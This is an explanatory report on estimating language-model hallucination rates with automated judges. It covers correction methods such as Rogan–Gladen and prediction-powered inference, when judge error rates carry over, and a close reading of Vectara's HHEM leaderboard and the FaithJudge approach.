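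Running a weak judge several times and taking a majority vote can make it miss more unsupported claims. Rautenberg and Schippkus prove in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) that the chance of accepting a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of votes, but only if the judge accepts fewer than half of wrong answers and its errors are independent. The weak judge passes 80% of unsupported claims, so a majority vote over five independent runs would lower its sensitivity from 20% to 6%.

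### A worked case: FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a judge that is given human annotations of other summaries of the same article. They tested it on FaithBench, whose labels include two middle categories, "benign" and "questionable". Outside those two categories, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones. Its reported rate was therefore 349 of 599, or 58%, compared with 66% by the human labels.

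FaithJudge's sensitivity, *s*, is 81% (95% interval 77% to 85%), and its specificity, *c*, is 87% (81% to 91%). The corrected rate is (0.583 + 0.867 − 1) / 0.680 = 66%, which matches the human rate. This match doesn't show that the correction works, because *s* and *c* came from the same 599 summaries, so the formula must return the human rate. If FaithJudge also flagged 58% of 599 new summaries, the corrected rate would again be 66%, but with a 95% interval of about 59% to 73%, even assuming that *s* and *c* had not changed.

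Including the middle categories changes the size and even the direction of the error:

| What counts as hallucinated | Human rate | FaithJudge's rate | *s* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, with benign and questionable left out | 66% | 58% | 81% | 87% |
| Unwanted only, with the middle categories counted as supported | 53% | 56% | 81% | 72% |
| Unwanted, benign and questionable | 73% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

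An evaluator therefore has to measure *s* and *c* under the same definition as the rate. With the values in the first row, FaithJudge understates true rates above 42% and overstates lower ones. If those values held for ordinary summaries with a true rate of 10%, FaithJudge would report 20%.

### When the judge reports almost nothing

If the reported rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in a given catalogue. A Claude model judged whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and Ravikumar checked its judgments against 201 human labels.

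For films, the reported rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to the small number of labels, since only 3 of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue. The published error figures also imply that the judge wrongly flagged 1 of the 40 films that were in the catalogue, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four reported rates.

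For toys, the correction gave usable results but widened the range of rates across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

A negative estimate usually means the true rate is too low for the judge to measure or *c* is slightly wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces such values with zero, which is reasonable as long as the interval is also reported. The study calculates its intervals by repeating the correction 10,000 times. Each time, it draws a new random sample of papers, draws new values of *s* and *c* that fit the labelled data, and applies the formula. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a hallucination rate, one would resample whole documents, because claims about the same document tend to share errors.

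A reported rate of zero can be even less informative. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the automatic check reported no failures, although human reviewers had confirmed 23, so the correction had no detected failures to scale up. The study also calculates that if the reported rate were 10%, a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100% would put the true rate between 29% and 56%. But the specificity was assumed, and the sensitivity was measured on patterns of failure while the rate counted turns of conversation. Likewise, a sensitivity measured on whole answers can't correct a rate that counts claims.

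A result of zero flagged claims is more useful if other labels show that the judge catches some errors. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 20% flags none of 1,000 claims. With 95% confidence, its long-run flag rate is below 0.3%, so the true hallucination rate is below about 1.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels without estimating *s* and *c*. Suppose there are 10,000 claims, and people label a random sample of 200:

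1. The judge flags 5.6% of the 9,800 unlabelled claims.
2. In the labelled sample, people mark 22% unsupported and the judge flags 6%. The judge is therefore 16 points too low.
3. Adding the 16 points to 5.6% gives an estimate of 21.6%.

One can also see this as an adjustment to the human rate. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of the labelled claims than of the others, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many bad claims. The adjustment therefore lowers the estimate from 22% to 21.6%.

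A refinement called PPI++ decides how far to trust that adjustment:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled claims − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the λ that minimises the variance. This λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. For the weak judge, it is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 21.8%.

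The next table gives the standard errors from the published formulas for a true rate of 20%, with 10,000 claims and 200 random labels. The strong judge again has *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.95.

| Method | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.7 points | 2.0 points |
| PPI | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |

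With PPI++, the weak judge does no harm but hardly helps. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all claims))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The strong judge's ρ² is 0.67, so using it with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 590 labels would give alone. The weak judge's ρ² is 0.10, which raises the equivalent number of labels only to 221. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

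*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper reports even smaller savings in practice. This limit does not apply to the strong judge when the true rate is 20%, because the judge is right about 94% of claims and the model gets only 80% right. When only 5% of claims are unsupported, the judge is slightly less accurate than the model, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give only as much precision as about 330 human labels alone.

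*Efficient Inference* also tests the methods on real data. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged which of two models had given the better answer in 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models, and the methods used 10% of the human preferences as labels. In some cases, intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate across 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it roughly 90% of the time, about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but, at 76 to 96 points, were too wide to be useful. By a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide, so the judges, whose *s* + *c* − 1 was only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing here.

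PPI needs a random sample of the claims under evaluation. If people labelled a larger share of the flagged claims than of the others, each label needs a weight, as in the earlier sampling example. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels per system and sets 15 as the minimum, but even 30 is too few when hallucinations are rare. Arawjo also warns against using the labelled claims to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will then perform better on them than on the rest.

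### When *s* and *c* do not carry over

Rogan–Gladen can use labels from an older or different set of claims, even if hallucinations were more common there. Lee and colleagues simulated this by keeping the judge's *s* and *c* fixed and varying the true rate in the labelled set. Their corrected rate stayed accurate, while PPI's did not. But the method assumes that *s* and *c* are the same in both sets, and they may differ for many reasons.

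A correction based on short sources can fail on longer ones. The earlier judge, with a 1% chance of a false entailment per chunk, reported a hallucination rate of 3.7% on sources of 100 chunks when the true rate was 10%. A correction based on single-chunk sources would leave the 3.7% almost unchanged.

Newer models may also make errors that are harder to detect, so a correction based on a judge's accuracy on older models can fail. Tamber and colleagues' published scores for Bespoke-MiniCheck imply a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 85% on the RAGTruth summaries, which come from older models. On the FaithBench summaries, the scores imply a sensitivity of 31%, a specificity of 81% and a reported hallucination rate of 27%. Correcting that 27% with the RAGTruth values gives 20%, which is even further from the human rate of 66%. The drop in sensitivity is probably larger than usual because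 FaithBench concentrates on hard cases.

A judge's error rate may vary even within one dataset. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a correction goes wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on certain kinds of item and the validation set contains those items in different proportions from the data being measured. For hallucination rates, the simplest protection is to label a fresh random sample whenever the sources, the tested model or the judge changes. If errors depend on source length and there are enough labels for both short and long sources, the evaluator can also correct the rate for each group separately and then combine the results.

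### Comparing two systems

Correcting two systems' rates with the same *s* and *c* can't change which one ranks higher, as long as *s* + *c* is above 1. The correction only widens the gap between them, so if the judge has ranked the systems wrongly, the corrected gap will be even further from the true one.

In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, for example, the small Llama judge reported rates of 22.3% for Gemma-2-9B and 12.7% for Mistral-7B, while the human rates were 38% and 51%. Correcting both systems with Gemma's *s* and *c* gives 38% and 16%. This widens the gap from 10 points to 22, with Gemma still above Mistral when it should be below.

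*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds the same problem when judges mark answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These are the estimated differences with Mistral Large as the judge, where a positive number favours Gemma:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
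| Rogan–Gladen, shared *s* and *c* | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate *s* and *c* | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with an *s* + *c* − 1 of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but it overstated the difference, and its interval missed the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. A check for differences in the judge's quality between the two models was inconclusive, so passing such a check does not make a shared correction safe.

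A judge can agree well with people overall and still distort a comparison. In one of Arawjo's simulations, two versions of a feedback tool differed by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the judge favoured longer text and scored them about equally, even though its agreement with the human labels was high, at 0.83. PPI with 15 labels per version estimated the difference at 1.43 points.

Each system in a comparison therefore needs its own labels. Labelling both systems' output for the same documents also helps, because differences in document difficulty then largely cancel out.

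### What to report

Readers can interpret an uncorrected rate if they know the judge's error rates. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that one of its detectors for invented figures missed 46.6% of the cases that human annotators confirmed, so it treats the detector's rates as lower bounds. The detector's precision was 95.1%, so if both percentages hold for the data being measured, the true rates are about 1.8 times the reported ones.

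The table below lists what a report should contain, with an invented example. It draws partly on the checklists in *Bias and Uncertainty* and Arawjo's paper.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Supported if the source alone establishes the claim; contradicted and absent claims both count as unsupported |
| Unit and denominator | 8,000 claims from 1,000 answers; 40 refusals excluded and reported separately |
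| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt and settings |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens, including the prompt and claim |
| Truncated share | 3% of inputs, all cut at the end |
| Threshold | Supported if the score is above 0.5; chosen on separate data |
| Human labels | 500 random claims from this system, each labelled by two people who could not see the judge's verdicts |
| Sensitivity | 36 of 60, or 60% (95% interval 47% to 71%) |
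| Specificity | 431 of 440, or 98% (96% to 99%) |
| Raw rate | 8.8% |
| Corrected rate | 11.9% by PPI++ (9.7% to 14.0%, treating claims as independent) |

The counts behind *s* and *c* are worth publishing alongside the percentages, because readers can use them to calculate their own intervals or try another correction. If the report compares several systems, each needs its own rows for the truncated share, human labels, sensitivity, specificity and both rates.

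## Reading published hallucination rates: the Vectara leaderboard and its judges

Few published hallucination rates come with all of these details. One of the best-known sources is a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when they summarise an article. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has maintained it since 2023.

Vectara asks every model to summarise the same articles, using the same prompt. Its own detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarised, so refusals don't affect the rate. It also publishes the answer rate (the share of articles summarised) and the average length of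 the summaries.

The prompt tells the summarizing model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. HHEM has no written definition of "supported", and its standard comes from its training data. According to Vectara, the first version was trained on NLI pairs and then on three sets of labelled claims and paraphrases. Tamber and colleagues say that the training details of HHEM-2.1-Open are confidential, apart from its use of RAGTruth. Readers therefore can't tell from the leaderboard how HHEM treats reasonable inferences or common knowledge.

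### The judge has changed several times

The next table lists the versions of HHEM. The last column gives the hallucination rate each version would report on the 900 RAGTruth summaries, estimated from its precision and recall. The true rate is about 23%.

| Version | Context limit, according to Vectara | Recall on RAGTruth summaries | Derived rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 (2023) | 512 tokens, for article and summary together | 9% | 4% |
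| HHEM-2.0 (2024) | None, as far as the hardware permits | 11% | 3% |
| HHEM-2.1 (2024, commercial) | 4,096 tokens | n/a | n/a |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (2024) | None | 32% | 10% |
| HHEM-2.3 (commercial) | Much longer than HHEM-2.1-Open's, with no figure | At least 76% | At least 17% |

HHEM-1.0's input length limit mattered even for short news articles. A quarter of the leaderboard's original articles had at least 424 words, or about 550 tokens before adding the summary, so at least a quarter of the article-summary pairs would have been too long for the judge.

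Vectara's post *HHEM v2* announces an unlimited context window for the next version, but it also reports a recall of only 10.8% on the RAGTruth summaries, with about 27 of the 900 flagged. Most of RAGTruth's sources are short, so the model's main weakness there was probably in comparing the summaries with their sources.

The "unlimited" input length of Vectara's detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, means only that the software accepts text of any length. Vectara tells users to ignore a warning that their input exceeds the maximum length, because the warning comes from T5, the older model on which Vectara built the detector. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, T5 was trained mainly on short inputs, so the detector may not judge a long article well even though it can process one.

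That post compares HHEM-2.1-Open with HHEM-2.3 on sources shorter and longer than 4,608 characters, or roughly 1,100 tokens. On interview transcripts, the open version's recall fell from 53% on the shorter sources to 33% on the longer ones, while HHEM-2.3's balanced accuracy stayed at about 78%. On council meetings, both versions did better with the longer sources, and the open version's recall rose from 35% to 67%. Length alone therefore doesn't predict how well the detector will do. The comparison is also little guide to how it performs on articles of 32,000 tokens, which the leaderboard now includes.

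HHEM-2.3's recall of at least 76% may be too high, because the model may have been trained on some of the summaries used to test it. Vectara divided the RAGTruth summaries into groups of at least 1,000, but RAGTruth's test set has only 900 summaries in total. More than half of the summaries Vectara used must have come from outside the test set, probably from the training set. HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on that set and still detected no more than 38% of the hallucinated summaries, so training on them is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models.

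Vectara sells access to HHEM-2.3 and uses these comparisons in its marketing. It ends its announcement of the new leaderboard by recommending HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders have few ways to check them. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the articles are private to stop developers from fitting their models to them. The current detector is also closed, so nobody outside the company can easily label a sample of the summaries and measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

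### Why the rates jumped in November 2025

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. By August 2025 the best models' rates ranged only from 0.6% to 1.1%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. With 1,000 articles, that is the difference between six hallucinated summaries and eleven, which could easily be chance.

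In November 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One example, from an electronic device's reference manual, explains which pins determine how the device starts up.

The rates were much higher. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate in the launch ranking, at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini-3-pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were also above 10%. With this many articles, chance would shift these rates by less than a point either way. The leaderboard has since grown to more than 100 models, and in May 2026 it still used HHEM-2.3 and over 7,700 articles, according to DEV.co.

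Vectara had tested many of the same models on the old leaderboard, so the rise doesn't mean that models became less faithful. Vectara attributes it to the harder articles. The new results give this some support, because rates are higher for complex and long articles even though the prompt and the judge are the same throughout. But a judge may also make more mistakes on a device manual than on a news story, and false alarms would produce the same pattern.

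The prompt and the judge changed as well. The new prompt gives more precise instructions and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. The August copy names HHEM-2.1 as the judge, while the new leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3. The table above suggests that replacing HHEM-2.1-Open with HHEM-2.3 could raise the reported rate from 10% to at least 17% on the same summaries. (Tamber and colleagues say that the old leaderboard used the open version. Vectara's own posts name the commercial one.)

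To separate these causes, Vectara could run the new judge on the old summaries, then have the same models summarise the old articles again with the new prompt. Its announcement contains no such comparison. Without one, a reader who sees a model's hallucination rate rise from 1% to 10% can't tell how much of the increase comes from longer articles and how much from a judge that catches more hallucinations.

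The judge's error rates on RAGTruth can't be used to correct the leaderboard's hallucination rates. HHEM-2.1-Open wrongly flagged 21 of the 696 faithful RAGTruth summaries, a false-alarm rate of 3%. The best models on the old leaderboard had reported hallucination rates well below that, so correcting for judge errors would make their rates negative. Either the judge had a lower false-alarm rate on the leaderboard's summaries, or the leaderboard used a different version of the judge.

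### Do short or copied summaries have an advantage?

The leaderboard scores whole summaries rather than individual claims, so short summaries have an advantage even with a perfect judge. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of getting any one claim wrong, independently of the others. If one writes three claims per summary and the other writes fifteen, their rates are 3% and 14%, almost the same as the two launch figures for the Gemini models. This example is invented, and length may have had nothing to do with the real gap. But summary length can vary widely under the 20% limit, which allows 4,800 words for an article of 24,000, so it helps to read the rate alongside the average summary length that Vectara publishes.

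Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article, or even all of it. Its low rate would be correct, because a copied sentence is faithful, but the rate wouldn't measure how well the model summarises.

A judge that relies on shared words would add its own bias, because copied text could hide an invented detail. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives what looks like an example. The source describes the film *Boyhood* without naming its director or writers. The summary names both, then repeats the plot description almost word for word. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary a nearly perfect score of 0.98, while HHEM-2.1 flagged it with a score of 0.26.

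Vectara's other examples are mixed. HHEM-1.0 gave only 0.61 to "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" as a rewording of a sentence about a man buying a drink in a bar. Vectara presents the pair as consistent, but the claim passed only narrowly, and it shares hardly any words with its source. When another claim used exactly the same words as its source but swapped who was a fan of whom, both HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1-Open scored it near zero, so they can't have been relying on shared words alone.

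These are a few examples that the developer chose. Luo and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's false alarms on heavily reworded summaries to low word overlap, which makes a similar bias plausible in other judges. The published tests of HHEM-2.3 group results by source length, not by how much of the source the summary copies, so they don't show whether it has this bias.

### FaithJudge

Some of the clearest evidence against HHEM comes from people who worked at Vectara. Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open on FaithBench, whose annotators had separated unwanted hallucinations from harmless or debatable ones. HHEM's balanced accuracy on whole summaries was 52.6%. Together with its macro-F1, this implies that it flagged only about 6% of the summaries, while annotators had marked 66% as containing unwanted hallucinations. Both percentages exclude summaries in the harmless and debatable categories.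 FaithBench's selection of hard articles may have lowered HHEM's score.

Tamber and colleagues propose an alternative, FaithJudge, in which a large language model decides whether a new summary contains a hallucination after seeing other models' summaries of the same article. Those summaries come with the passages that people marked as hallucinated, a label for each passage and the relevant parts of the source. In the test on FaithBench, the judge saw nine of an article's ten summaries with their annotations and assessed the tenth.

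The errors FaithJudge is meant to catch can be small. In one example, a news story calls paraxylene a "reportedly carcinogenic" chemical, and Grok-3's summary leaves out "reportedly". The summary also changes "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion to "no casualties". FaithJudge flagged both changes. Tamber and colleagues consider the first critical because, to their knowledge, there isn't enough evidence that the chemical causes cancer.

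The table below gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench for the same models with and without annotated examples. The middle column shows the better result from two prompts without examples.

| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 58.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.4% | 71.9% |
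| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by 11 to 19 points. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, perhaps because it couldn't use the long, detailed prompt, although the even smaller Qwen model could.

FaithJudge, with o3-mini-high as its judge, still flags too few summaries, most noticeably those by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen. Its sensitivity rises as the prompt includes more annotated examples, while its specificity falls slightly. The number of examples therefore affects the reported rate, and two FaithJudge rates are comparable only if their prompts included a similar number of examples.

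Tamber and colleagues also compared FaithJudge's and the HHEM leaderboard's rankings of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human ranking, and the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order. A random ordering would reverse about 22, so the leaderboard was only moderately better than chance at ordering these ten models.

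That comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge, because its ranking and the human one use the same FaithBench articles, while the HHEM ranking presumably comes from the leaderboard's full set. Some of the 16 inversions may reflect models doing relatively better on ordinary articles than on difficult ones. The human ranking here also counts harmless and debatable hallucinations, which affects the order.

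FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it is hard to extend to thousands of new ones. Its examples also come from older models, so they may be less help when a newer model makes a mistake that none of those models made.

Tamber and colleagues use FaithJudge for a second leaderboard, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions written from structured data. A model's overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall rate was 7.6%, but FaithJudge flagged 18 of its 72 FaithBench summaries and only 1 of its 139 answers to RAGTruth questions. The RAGTruth part leaves out sources on which none of the original models had hallucinated, so those that remain are probably harder than average. A FaithJudge rate and an HHEM rate for the same model therefore come from different tasks and articles as well as different judges.

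### One judge or several

Changing the model inside FaithJudge changes the rates too. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses, and their own. These rates are calculated from the published counts, with 511 responses per model:

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
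| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini-high more than triples between the most lenient judge and the strictest. The only change in the rankings is that the top two models swap places when Gemini is the judge. None of the three judges ranked itself above a model that both of the others ranked higher, so there is no obvious sign here that judges favour their own output.

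Google designed FACTS Grounding, its benchmark of how well models keep to a document, with that risk in mind. The original version combined judgments from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so no single company's model determined the result. Vectara's leaderboard relies on one detector, and Galileo's Hallucination Index, another published ranking, relied on GPT-4o alone.

A panel doesn't always do better than a single judge. In the FaithJudge tests, a majority vote of the three models in the table had higher balanced accuracy than o3-mini-high alone on three of the four sets of responses, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, but lower on the fourth. In an earlier test on FaithBench, a panel of Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o scored 80.7%, while o3-mini-high scored 84.0%. Tamber and colleagues kept the single judge, mainly because of cost.

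A judge's name may not be enough to identify it. When Vectara tested GPT-4 on the RAGTruth summaries, it found a precision of 82% and a recall of 27%. The RAGTruth paper had reported 47% and 82%, with what Vectara describes as the same prompt template. If the true hallucination rate is 23%, Vectara's figures imply a reported rate of 7%, and the paper's imply 40%. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the model in between, and argues that this makes prompted judges unreliable. A company that trains its own detector avoids this problem only while it keeps the same version, and Vectara has replaced HHEM several times.

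Google has since included a revised version of FACTS Grounding in a broader FACTS Leaderboard, which also tests what models know without a document and how well they use search. The best models get facts wrong about a third of the time, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Because that figure covers factual accuracy in general, it can't be compared with the 3.3% or 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard.
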